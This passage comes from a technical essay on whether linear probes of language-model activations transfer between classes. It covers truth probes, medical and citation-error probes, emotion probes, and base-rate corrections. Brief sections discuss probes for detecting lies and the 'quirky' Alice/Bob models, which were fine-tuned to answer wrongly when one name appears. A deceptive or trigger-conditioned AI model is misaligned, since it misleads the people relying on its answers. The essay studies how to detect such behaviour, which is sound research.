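Noise in the estimated means pulls measured cosines towards 0. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, each with standard deviation 1, and the true means are 8 apart along the same direction in both classes. With 50 examples per group, the noise adds about 2 × 4,096/50 ≈ 164 to the squared length of each estimated difference, whose true value is 64. The expected cosine is then about 64/(64 + 164) = 0.28 instead of 1. Real activations vary mostly along fewer axes, which reduces the problem. A simple check is to split one class in half and compute the cosine between the two halves' directions. Directions from two different classes are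 unlikely to agree better than directions from two samples of the same class.

### Separating the direction from the threshold

The colour effect r_C cancelled from the shape direction, but it shifts all the blue shapes together. The midpoint of the red means is r₀ + r_C, and the midpoint of the blue means is r₀ − r_C. If the red probe's threshold lies halfway between the red groups, the blue midpoint scores −2 w · r_C. This score would have to be 0 for the threshold to carry over.

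Suppose the alignment is perfect, the blue means are four standard deviations apart, and this shift is −3 standard deviations. The blue squares now score −1 on average and the blue circles −5. The probe labels nearly every circle correctly but only 16% of the squares, for an accuracy of 58%. The AUC is still 0.998. Subtracting the blue class's own mean activation before scoring restores the accuracy to 98%. With α = 0, both accuracy and AUC would be near one half with or without the subtraction.

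A transfer matrix should therefore include the AUC and the accuracy before and after centring each class. If centring restores the accuracy, the direction transferred but the threshold did not. If the AUC is near 0.5, the direction did not transfer. Centring on the overall mean needs no labels, but that mean is midway between the means of the examples with and without the concept only when half of the examples have it. Marks and Tegmark always centred their data and used probes without a constant, so their transfer accuracies mainly measure whether directions transfer.

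When the medical probes were tested on questions rewritten in other styles, their thresholds transferred less well than their directions. The AUC fell only moderately, but in one model the best cut-off for the probe's estimated probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. Someone who kept the textbook cut-off would have concluded that the probe transferred much less well than the AUC indicates.

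### Truth across topics and negations

The study of truth in the LLaMA-2 models found that the directions separating true from false statements often, but not always, aligned. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the statements vary both in truth and in a second feature, whose correlation with truth changes sign between a dataset and its opposite. For the city statements, this feature is plausibility. Their example is the close association between "Beijing" and "China". In the notation of the coloured shapes, truth is the common part r_S and association is the interaction r_SC. If this suggestion is right, opposite directions mean that association varies more than truth, and right angles mean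 that the two vary about equally.

This also explains why training on statements together with their opposites should help. Averaging the two differences cancels the interaction and leaves the common part. Adding negated city statements to the training data did improve transfer, but mostly to negated statements about Spanish words, so the probe may simply have needed training examples containing the word "not". Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" is better evidence, because it improved average accuracy on datasets that don't resemble number comparisons. But it also reduced the difference-of-means direction's effect on the 13-billion-parameter model's own judgments about Spanish words, from 0.71 to 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1. The study doesn't explain this drop.

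Researchers have disagreed about whether a probe's failure on negated statements comes from the probe or the model. Levinstein and Herrmann attributed it to the probing methods. Bao and colleagues attribute it to the model, after training four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and testing them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

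That pattern favours their explanation, but they counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, so six successes out of six do not mean the directions are the same. They also tested transfer only from affirmative to negated statements, at one layer per model. Llama-2-7B had a clear best layer for only one topic, Spanish translation, and its probes might have done better at other layers. Both studies found a connection between a model's ability and its alignment, which is reasonably good evidence for it, but both used Llama models.

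Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on compound statements, which, like negated ones, keep the facts the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes transferred to statements joined by "and" and by "or" on every topic, though less well to "or" on three of them. Because the training data already covered these facts, the test shows whether a probe can handle new syntax more than whether it can judge new facts. Transfer to a different task is harder. According to Mishra and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that truth probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills but fail across families of tasks.

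### A change of exam

The medical matrix helps narrow down what breaks transfer. Mishra and colleagues used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They gave the models each question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The probes used the activation at the last token of the question, and their average AUC on held-out textbook-style questions was 0.775.

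Training on seven medical specialties and testing on the other eight reduced the AUC by only 0.031. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rewrote every question and answer in three new styles. The AUC fell by 0.047 for questions phrased as a patient would ask them, 0.079 for casual internet language and 0.144 for the abbreviated language of clinical notes. Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three new ones, so part of the loss came from narrow training data.

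The larger loss came from changing the exam. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, the MedQA probes averaged 0.561, a drop of 0.21. Probes trained on MedMCQA and tested on MedQA did little better, at 0.607. On medical questions from MMLU, another exam collection, the MedQA probes dropped by only 0.12.

Mishra and colleagues describe the loss on MedMCQA as roughly twice the loss from style. That comparison uses a fixed layer for the exams but a separately chosen layer for each style. With a layer chosen from textbook questions alone, the losses are 0.21 on MedMCQA and 0.160 from style, a much smaller gap.

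Format does not seem to explain the failure. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions as MedQA-style patient cases, with the answers copied word for word, left the AUC at 0.559. By elimination, the study attributes the failure to how the exam writers constructed the items, most plausibly the wrong answers. The MedQA probes reached 0.727 on the same 100 items when Sonnet rewrote the answers as well as the questions, which fits this explanation.

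Another possible explanation is that small models may have learned few of the MedMCQA answers, so the labels there would have little to do with anything the models represent. A probe would then do badly both when tested on MedMCQA and when trained on it, and alignment would not explain either failure. The result on the fully rewritten items counts against this, because the underlying facts were the same. That result is not decisive, because the rewriting tended to expand the wrong answers and could have made them easier to spot.

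### Invented citations and professional rules

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report an unusually clear transfer failure in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (the identifier of a publication) against a database and web searches. They then trained a separate probe on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect errors in each of the five fields, using activations at that field's tokens. They balanced correct and incorrect examples and kept each topic entirely in either the training or test set.

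Probes tested in the field they were trained on had AUCs between 0.812 and 0.922. In the 20 transfers between fields, AUCs were between 0.46 and 0.59. A shifted threshold cannot explain AUCs this low. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes each field's errors in a distinct part of its activation space.

Poor transfer between fields does not rule out a general signal that the model is inventing a reference. Changing the field also changes the tokens, so a probe trained only on the digits of years is tested on people's names. Each probe may also have relied on cues specific to its field. The year probe did best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUC of 0.830, and the model can hardly have recalled a paper's date that early. More likely, the probe learned that some years are wrong more often than others, a cue that will not transfer to other fields.

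The study's intervention is weak evidence of some overlap. Switching off 224 neurons associated with title errors raised the accuracy of titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and that of years from 48.5% to 54.5%. But the test used only about 100 references per condition, so a gain of six points could be chance. Testing all the fields at the same position, such as the end of the reference, would keep the tokens from changing with the class. Training a probe on four fields and testing it on the fifth would then be a better test of a shared signal.

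Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, found that probes transferred between some classes and not others. He wrote 100 questions each about financial compliance, medical protocols and transport, and gave the models every question with a correct and an incorrect one-token answer. The probes classified answers as correct or incorrect from the activation at the answer. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, transfer between finance and medicine reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96 at the final layer, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for transfer to or from transport.

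Marín calls this a structural asymmetry, meaning a difference between pairs of domains rather than between the two directions of one pair. He attributes it to the regulatory and numerical structure that the finance and medicine questions share. That is plausible, because many of the transport questions are not about regulations. Some depend on whether an object is too heavy to carry, and others on whether a car has to be at the car wash for someone to wash it. The kind of knowledge that makes an answer wrong therefore changed along with the class.

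The within-domain scores on the diagonal of this matrix also need checking. These AUCs were nearly perfect, but cross-validated probes, apparently trained on all the questions together, reached only 62% to 76% accuracy at the final layer. The domains' directions may differ so much that a single probe works poorly across them. Or the within-domain scores may include training examples, which a probe can always fit when it is trained on 200 activations of at least 2,048 numbers each. In either case, the contrast between the pairs of domains holds, because every transfer score comes from a domain the probe wasn't trained on.

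### What success and failure in both directions support

Success in both directions supports only the claim that, at the chosen layer and token position, the differences between positives and negatives in the two classes are positively aligned along some feature that accompanies the concept in both. Identifying that feature requires testing more classes. For example, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that among simple factual statements, the true ones are also the ones most people believe. Adding more topics of the same sort cannot separate truth from common belief, but adding a class of popular misconceptions could.

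Ordinary success on the transfer test also doesn't show that the concept has exactly one direction in every class. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, identify stricter requirements that would show this. They consider probes trained on some combinations of two-valued concepts, such as three of the four combinations of shape and colour. The probes must classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted combinations they were trained on. For standard training by gradient descent, they prove that probes can meet these requirements only if the activations are a sum of one vector per concept, with the directions for different concepts at right angles.

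In that case the interaction r_SC is zero and α is 1. An AUC of 0.8 in both directions falls far short of the proof's requirements. Real image models only partly meet them, and Uselis and colleagues found that models closer to this structure did better on unseen combinations.

If each probe scores well on its own class but has an AUC near 0.5 on the other, this supports the claim that the two probes use different directions in activation space. To conclude that the model itself represents the classes separately, an auditor would also need to rule out cues peculiar to each class, mismatched negatives and an unsuitable layer. A probe trained on several classes can then be tested on a class left out of its training. If it succeeds, the model has a usable common direction that the single-class probes missed. If it fails, the case for separate representations is stronger, though the classes could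 still share a code that no linear probe can detect.

AUCs far below 0.5 in both directions mean that the classes share an axis but their positives lie at opposite ends of it, as with "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Reversing the sign of the score would turn such a probe into a good one, but an auditor with no labels in the new class cannot tell from the scores alone that the sign needs reversing.

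## Reading transfer that works in one direction only

If a probe trained on class A does poorly on class B, while a probe trained on B does well on A, B's probe may have found the concept and A's probe a shortcut. But the same pattern also appears when one class has a stronger signal, when a probe had too little training data, or when one class is a special case of the other.

### What a success proves

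If B's probe separates the positives from the negatives in A, then a flat boundary can separate them, because the probe's own boundary does. The probe wasn't fitted to A's labels, so Cover's result about how easily a linear probe can fit labels doesn't weaken this conclusion. If A's probe fails on B, that doesn't prove B is inseparable, because another boundary may work perfectly. For example, if the two classes' directions are at right angles, A's probe performs at chance on B however good B's own probe is.

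Transfer one way is also enough to show that the two classes share a direction. B's probe direction ranks the examples correctly in both classes, although each class may need its own threshold. The failure of A's probe means only that training on A did not find this direction.

### An easier target or a keyword

Let s_A and s_B be the separations of the two classes and α their alignment. If the noise is the same in every direction and in both classes, the formula derived for the coloured shapes gives these AUCs:

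A to B: Φ(s_B α / √2)

B to A: Φ(s_A α / √2)

Only the target's separation differs between the two. Setting α = 1 gives each probe's AUC on its own class.

If s_A = 4, s_B = 1.5 and α = 0.6, the AUC is Φ(0.64) = 0.74 from A to B and Φ(1.70) = 0.96 from B to A. Transfer looks one-way here because B is a harder class for any probe. Even B's own probe has an AUC of only 0.86, while A's own probe has an AUC of 0.998.

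To correct for this, convert each AUC back with the inverse function Φ⁻¹ and divide the transfer score by the target's own score:

Φ⁻¹(AUC from A to B) / Φ⁻¹(AUC of B's own probe) = (s_B α / √2) / (s_B / √2) = α.

Here the ratio is 0.64/1.06 = 0.6 from A to B and 1.70/2.83 = 0.6 from B to A, so the two probes transfer equally well relative to what is achievable in each target.

In an example with a real shortcut, the concept shifts activations by 2.4 standard deviations along the same direction in both classes. In A, the positives also contain a telltale keyword, which shifts them by 3.2 standard deviations in a perpendicular direction. The difference between the means is (2.4, 3.2) in A, with length 4, and (2.4, 0) in B, so the alignment is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The AUC is 0.85 from A to B and 0.96 from B to A, and both ratios are again 0.6.

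A's probe now puts more weight on the keyword than on the concept, but the ratios are the same as before. The first example could also involve a keyword. There, A's difference has a component of 2.4 along B's direction and 3.2 perpendicular to it, and the 3.2 could come from a keyword or from a part of the concept that the examples in B lack. The four AUCs would be the same either way, so one-way transfer with equal ratios can't distinguish a shortcut from a stronger signal.

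Ratios well below 1 still show that the directions for A and B differ. If A only had a stronger signal along the same direction as B, each transferred probe would do as well as the target's own, and both ratios would be 1. The keyword example is also distinctive because B's probe scores 0.96 on both classes, picking up the same shift of 2.4 in each. But this match appears only if the concept is equally strong in both classes, so it is no more than a hint.

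### Training on the weaker class

These examples assume unlimited training data. With limited data, the weaker class produces a worse probe, which might cancel the benefit of testing on the stronger one. Suppose each probe is a difference of means from n examples per group in d dimensions. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

ρ = s / √(s² + 2d/n),

where s is the separation of the training class. If the two classes share one true direction, the transferred probes achieve these separations:

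A to B: s_A s_B / √(s_A² + 2d/n)

B to A: s_A s_B / √(s_B² + 2d/n)

The numerators are equal, and the second denominator is smaller because B is the weaker class. With equal amounts of data, training on the weaker class and testing on the stronger one always gives the better score. The gap almost vanishes if 2d/n is much larger than both squared separations, and it can reverse if the weaker class has far fewer examples.

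Neuroscientists encountered this asymmetry before researchers looked for it in language models. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated a brain region of 900 voxels, the small volumes that make up a scan. In each of two datasets, 392 voxels responded differently to two conditions, and the rest did not respond. The datasets had the same underlying pattern and 16 trials per condition, and differed only in noise. Two standard linear classifiers generalised better from the noisier dataset to the cleaner one than in the reverse direction. When the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other, the accuracies in the two directions differed by more than 10 percentage points. When the ratios were equal, the asymmetry disappeared.

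The formula agrees well with this result. Signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.4 correspond to separations of about 1.5 and 12.1, and 2d/n is 112.5. With these values, a difference-of-means probe with an ideal threshold would be about 80% accurate when trained on the noisy dataset and tested on the clean one, and about 72% accurate in the other direction. Raising the cleaner dataset's signal-to-noise ratio to 0.5 widens the gap to about 13 points.

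Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck were responding to more elaborate explanations. They cite a 2009 study by Eger and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on brain activity for written digits worked for quantities of dots, but not the reverse. Eger and colleagues took this as support for a theory in which only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also respond to digits. The simulations show that a difference in noise is enough to produce such an asymmetry, but not that it did so in that experiment.

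Another of their simulations suggests that the older explanation is possible. When the informative voxels of one dataset were a subset of the other's, classifiers generalised better from the subset to the full set than the reverse, even with the same amount of noise in both. The classifier trained on the full set gives weight to voxels that carry no information in the other dataset, which is geometrically the same as A's probe giving weight to a keyword that B lacks.

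According to van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, some researchers average the scores for the two directions, some report only one and some report both. An average of 0.85 could come from 0.74 and 0.96 or from 0.85 twice, so researchers should report both directions, along with each class's own score.

### When the ratios differ

Unequal ratios mean that the simple model of the two classes is wrong somewhere, possibly because the noise is uneven. For example, if both separations are 3 and the alignment is 0.6, but activations in B vary twice as much along A's direction as along B's own, the extra variation lowers the A-to-B ratio from 0.6 to 0.3. The B-to-A ratio stays at 0.6. This is probably common, since real activations vary far more along some axes than others. An auditor can check for this by measuring the distance between the target's mean scores separately from the spread of scores within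 each group.

A badly estimated probe produces a different pattern. Suppose the classes share one direction, both have a separation of 4, and activations have 4,096 dimensions. A's probe is trained on 500 examples per group and B's on 20. A's probe then has an AUC of 0.98 on both classes, and B's has 0.71 on both. The ratio from A to B is 3.6, because A's probe does much better on B than B's own probe. The ratio from B to A is 0.28. A ratio above 1 is a strong sign that the target's own probe should be trained on more data. The two ratios multiply to 1, the square of the true alignment, because each probe's estimation error raises one ratio and lowers the other by the same factor.

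The ratios can also differ when one category contains the other. Let A be deception, with equal numbers of lies and misleading statements that are literally true, and let B be lies alone. Suppose lies shift activations by 4 standard deviations in one direction, and misleading truths shift them by 4 in a perpendicular direction. A's probe points halfway between these directions and has an AUC of 0.98 on lies. B's probe ranks the lies in A almost perfectly but ranks the misleading truths at chance, so its AUC on A is only (0.998 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The probe with the broader training data transfers better in this example, although neither probe uses a shortcut.

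The table collects these examples, with a test for each cause.

| Cause | AUC, A to B | AUC, B to A | Ratio, A to B | Ratio, B to A | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger signal in A, same direction | 0.86 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 | Compare each transfer score with the target's own score |
| Stronger signal in A, partly different direction | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Remove suspected cues from A and retrain; little should change |
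| Keyword in A | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Remove the keyword from A and retrain; A to B should rise to 0.96 |
| Uneven noise in B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Measure B's spread along each probe's direction |
| Too little training data for B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 0.28 | Train B's probe on more examples |
| A contains B | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.34 | Score each subcategory of A separately |

Adding noise to A until the two classes are equally hard is a useful check, but it can't replace removing the keyword. The noise makes the two AUCs equal in each of the first three rows, including the one with the shortcut. Rewriting the text to remove the keyword changes only what the probe can learn from that word. But a researcher has to suspect a cue before removing it, so a cue that nobody thought of would remain.

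Errors in the labels, or different shares of positives in the two classes, can produce asymmetry as well.

### Emotions with and without emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested whether probes for emotions depend on words such as "devastated" and "furious". Set A has 80 crowdsourced texts that name the emotion. Set B has 96 short scenes that a clinical psychologist wrote to convey the emotion through the situation alone. One scene about grief describes a table set for two, with cold coffee and an urn. Both sets cover eight emotions, and the probes had to identify the right one. In all six models, probes transferred better from B to A than from A to B.

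The ratios in the table are approximate because they come from applying the two-group formula to these eight-way scores. Each probe's AUC on held-out texts from A was between 0.999 and 1.000. A score printed as 1.000 could be as low as 0.9995, so the table gives only an upper limit for the ratio from B to A.

| Model | B's own AUC | AUC, A to B | AUC, B to A | Ratio, A to B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
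| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.58 | at most 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 | 0.62 | at most 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.69 | at most 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.64 | at most 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.63 | at most 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.69 | at most 0.53 |

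Keeman concludes that the probes trained on B captured a purer emotion signal, while those trained on A relied partly on emotion words. The claim about A is plausible, but the asymmetry does not establish the claim about B. A is an exceptionally easy target, which raises the score of any probe with a positive alignment. Relative to the score achievable on each target, transfer from B to A was worse than transfer from A to B in every model.

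That reversal is fragile too. The ratios would be equal if the AUCs within A were between 0.991 and 0.998. With only 80 texts, the difference between these values and the reported ones is only a few misranked pairs per emotion. So the scores are consistent with equal ratios and don't show that either probe is purer. The study also gives two values for some transfers. For the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC from A to B is 0.925 in one place and 0.904 in another, which nearly doubles the gap between the directions.

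The ratios from A to B are more reliable, since B's own scores are further from the ceiling. These ratios are about 0.6 to 0.7, which suggests that the two sets have partly different directions. In the two smallest models, the probes trained on B scored about as well on A as on B, as in the keyword example. In the larger models, they scored worse on A than on B, so B probably has features that A lacks.

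The sets differ in authorship as well as in emotion words, since many people wrote the texts in A and one psychologist wrote all of those in B. In four of the six models, activations clustered more by set than by emotion. A cleaner test would be to remove the emotion words from the texts in A, retrain the probes, and see whether transfer to B improves.

Keeman also reports that the asymmetry shrinks with scale, from about 11 points in the 1-billion-parameter models to between 1.5 and 3.5 in the larger ones, and attributes this to more similar representations of the two kinds of text. The ratios suggest that most of the shrinkage instead came from B becoming easier. If the ratio had stayed at its 1-billion-parameter average of 0.60, the larger models' better scores within B would alone have raised the average A-to-B AUC from 0.83 to about 0.91. The actual average was 0.93, so the representations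 may also have become somewhat more similar.

### Same or different on CLIP

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports a much more extreme asymmetry in networks trained to judge whether two objects in an image were identical. The objects were squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of real things. The strongest models started from CLIP, which had already learned to match pictures with captions. The transformer version of CLIP reached 99.1% accuracy on shapes after training on squiggles, but only 50.0% on squiggles after training on shapes, which is no better than guessing.

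The squiggle task is possible despite this failure, since the model trained on squiggles reached 99.6% on new squiggles. Linear probes on CLIP's original output also reached between 80% and 100% on new objects of the type they were trained on, depending on the type.

The gap is too large for the formula to explain. An accuracy of 99.6% on squiggles implies a separation of about 5.3 standard deviations. The alignment would have to be below 0.01 for a probe trained on shapes to be at most 51% accurate on squiggles. But then 99.1% accuracy in the other direction would require the means for shapes to be about 500 standard deviations apart. The threshold explains part of the gap, as Tartaglini and colleagues note, because accuracy falls to 50% if a model gives every image the same answer.

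The larger problem is that Tartaglini and colleagues updated all of the network's weights instead of training probes. The model trained on squiggles and the model trained on shapes therefore compute different activations, while the formula compares two directions in the same activation space. The result can show what each kind of training teaches a network but not how the original CLIP represents sameness.

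The study attributes much of the pattern to colour and texture. A model trained on shapes can compare colours and ignore outlines, but this fails on squiggles, which have no colour. The transformers generally relied on colour and texture, and learned to compare outlines only when the training images lacked both. Transfer between shapes and photographs, which share these cues, was nearly perfect in both directions.

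But colour can't be the whole explanation. Handwritten characters have no colour or texture either, yet the transformer trained on squiggles scored 97.7% on characters, while the one trained on characters scored 55.3% on squiggles. The asymmetry did disappear with a convolutional version of CLIP, which scored 82.9% and 82.1% in the same comparison. In one of five training runs, the transformer trained on squiggles generalised much less well.

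### Alice and Bob

In both of these studies, one class was easier than the other. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied two classes that are about equally hard. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one higher than it should be.

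The probes learned to recognise correct answers from prompts with Alice, and the researchers then tested them on prompts with Bob. To measure success, they used the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a form of logistic regression, recovered 89% of the gap between them on average. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89, so this is an AUC of about 0.85. When probes were trained on easy questions with Alice and tested on hard ones with Bob, the best method still recovered 75% of the gap.

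Dividing by a gap causes trouble when the gap is small, just as dividing by a near-perfect score did in the emotion study. On hard questions about who wrote a book, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64, and the recovered share ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 depending on the method. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUCs across datasets before calculating the overall share.

Truth was almost equally easy to decode in the two contexts. On hard questions, probes trained on the correct answers in each context had a final-layer AUC of 0.867 with Alice and 0.862 with Bob. If truth transferred much better in one direction, a stronger signal in one context could not explain the difference.

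The experiment from Bob to Alice does not test this, because its probes were trained on Bob's answers instead of the correct ones, so the concept changed along with the class. A true reverse test would train probes on correct answers in Bob's prompts and test them on correct answers in Alice's. The experiment does give evidence that the model represents Bob's answers across contexts. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the probes did not generally switch to following the model's correct output when the name changed to Alice.

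The forward test is also ambiguous, because the correct answer in Alice's prompts is also the answer the model will give, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either. In Bob's prompts, the two are always opposite on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the output. Tracking the output is a worse shortcut than relying on a keyword that the second class lacks, because it reverses the probe's answer on every question where Alice and Bob disagree.

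### Exclusive-or patterns

On the questions where the two characters disagree, the model outputs "true" if the statement is true and the name is Alice, or if the statement is false and the name is Bob. With the labels reversed, this is an exclusive-or, a rule that is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds.

Comparisons of numbers have the same structure. Let a be +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it is smaller, and let b be +1 for the words "larger than" and −1 for "smaller than". A statement is true when a and b have the same sign. If the model encodes only a and b, its activations form a square:

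| Statement | a | b | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 is larger than 3 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| 3 is larger than 7 | −1 | +1 | no |
| 7 is smaller than 3 | +1 | −1 | no |
| 3 is smaller than 7 | −1 | −1 | yes |

Within each wording, a probe that uses only *a* separates true from false perfectly. But the two probes point in opposite directions, and the true statements sit at diagonally opposite corners of the square, so no flat boundary can separate them from the false ones. A perfect score on each class therefore doesn't imply that one boundary works for both.

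A common boundary exists if the model also encodes the product ab, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. In terms of the coloured shapes, ab is the common part and a is the interaction. Transfer therefore fails both ways if the two are equally large. If ab is twice as large as a, the alignment is 0.6 and transfer may be good. However small ab is, a probe trained on both wordings can classify every statement correctly using ab alone, at least without noise.

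In the reverse case, the concept is a simple feature and its product with the class is the distraction. A product 0.3 times as large as the concept does little harm, since it still leaves an alignment of 0.83. But language models seem to encode some products with no obvious use. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, for example, a linear probe can detect whether a statement begins with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both.

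A feature that represents the product of the concept and the class can spoil transfer even if nothing in the training data looks like a shortcut. When every training example comes from one class, this feature is perfectly correlated with the concept. More examples from that class won't help, but examples from a second class can separate the two.

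## Correcting for base rates and label noise

Transfer can also look one-way because the test sets differ. The classes may have different base rates (the share of inputs with the concept) or different amounts of label noise (errors in the labels). Either difference can lower a probe's score in one class even if the model represents the concept identically in both.

### Scores that depend on the base rate

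Take a probe with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and run it on 10,000 inputs of which 1% have the concept. It flags 90 of the 100 positives and 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so only 90 of its 585 flags are correct. This share, 15%, is the probe's precision. For a base rate π, sensitivity S and false positive rate F,

precision = Sπ / (Sπ + F(1 − π)).

The table shows the formula's results for the same probe at four base rates, along with the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of a rule that never flags anything.

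| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 49% | 94.8% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 95.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

As the concept becomes rarer, the probe's precision falls sharply while its accuracy rises slightly. At a base rate of 5% or less, a rule that never flags anything is more accurate than the probe.

Sensitivity is calculated only from the positives and the false positive rate only from the negatives, so neither changes on average when the proportion of positives changes. The AUC doesn't either, because it is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. This holds only if real use contains the same kind of positives as the test set. If lies in real use are both rarer and subtler, every score can change.

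A transfer matrix of precisions can therefore be misleading. Suppose the probes trained on A and on B both have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on both classes. If half of A's test examples are positive but only 5% of B's are, the A probe has a precision of 49% on B, and the B probe has a precision of 95% on A.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, avoids this problem. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, used it to choose the layer for each probe. Always predicting the more common label would have been right 99.92% of the time for one of its models, 87.57% for another and 67.49% for a third. For the first model, ordinary accuracy could hardly have distinguished a good layer from a useless one. But balanced accuracy is still unreliable when one group has very few examples. Each model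 produced 2,560 validation responses, so the first model had only about two in the rarer group, if the responses count equally. Misclassifying one of those two would lower balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

### How many positives an AUC needs

The AUC has the same difficulty with rare positives. Suppose a probe's scores have nothing to do with the concept, and there are a great many negatives. The share of negatives that score below a given positive is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which gives it a variance of 1/12. The AUC is the average of this share over the m positives, so its standard deviation is about 1/√(12m). With n negatives, the exact value, if no scores are tied, is

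√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

If a probe doesn't transfer, the standard error of its AUC is 0.018 with 500 positives and 500 negatives, but 0.092 with 10 positives and 990 negatives. An AUC of 0.65 would therefore be overwhelming evidence of transfer in the first case and weak evidence in the second. In a matrix of 20 independent transfer scores, each from a test with 10 positives and 990 negatives, the highest score would average about 0.67 even if none of the probes transferred.

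Extra negatives soon help very little. With 10 positives, going from 10 negatives to 50 lowers the standard deviation from 0.132 to 0.101, but 990 negatives lower it only to 0.092. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, similarly recommend that training data include all the available positives and seldom more than two to five times as many negatives. Their example has 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, and the countries were at war in only 1,042 of them.

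### Correcting the probe's constant

A researcher who follows this advice trains the probe on data in which the concept is far more common than it will be in use. The probabilities from logistic regression are then too high. If the share of positives is q in the training data and π in the new data, King and Zeng's correction replaces the constant b with

b − ln[ ((1 − π)/π) × (q/(1 − q)) ].

For a probe trained on balanced data and used at a base rate of 1%, the correction subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from the score. An input with a score of 3 has an estimated probability of 95% before the correction and 17% after it. The weights stay the same, so the ranking of inputs and the AUC do too.

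The correction assumes that the training positives are a random sample of all positives, and the training negatives a random sample of all negatives. King and Zeng warn against comparing a hospital's liver cancer patients with a random sample of people without liver cancer, because the two groups also differ in how inclined they are to seek care. Similarly, a probe trained on lies from staged scenarios and honest answers from ordinary chats will partly learn to detect staging, and changing the constant can't fix that.

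The original probabilities also have to be accurate for the training mix. King and Zeng worked with models of a few variables, but a probe with 4,096 weights can separate its training data perfectly and then give probabilities near 0 or 1 for almost every example. Such a probe would first need recalibration on held-out examples. King and Zeng also describe an alternative, weighting the training examples so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. This is more robust when the logistic formula is wrong, but somewhat less efficient when the formula is right.

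Difference-of-means probes need less correction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trained such probes on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives per concept, to keep imbalance from biasing the direction or the accuracy estimate. For the direction, equal numbers mainly reduce noise. Each mean comes from one group alone, so the base rate doesn't change the expected difference between the means. But with 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, the variance of the estimated difference would be about five times as large.

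### Estimating how common the concept is

An auditor who runs a probe on unlabelled inputs may want to know how many of them have the concept. The share of flagged inputs is a poor estimate, because a probe with a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 5% of the inputs even when none has the concept. The expected share of flagged inputs is

f = Sπ + F(1 − π),

and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

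π = (f − F) / (S − F).

If the probe from the first table flags 6% of the inputs, the estimate is 0.01/0.85, or 1.2%. If it flags 4%, the estimate is −1.2%. This impossible value may be due to sampling error, or to an assumed sensitivity or false positive rate that is wrong for these inputs.

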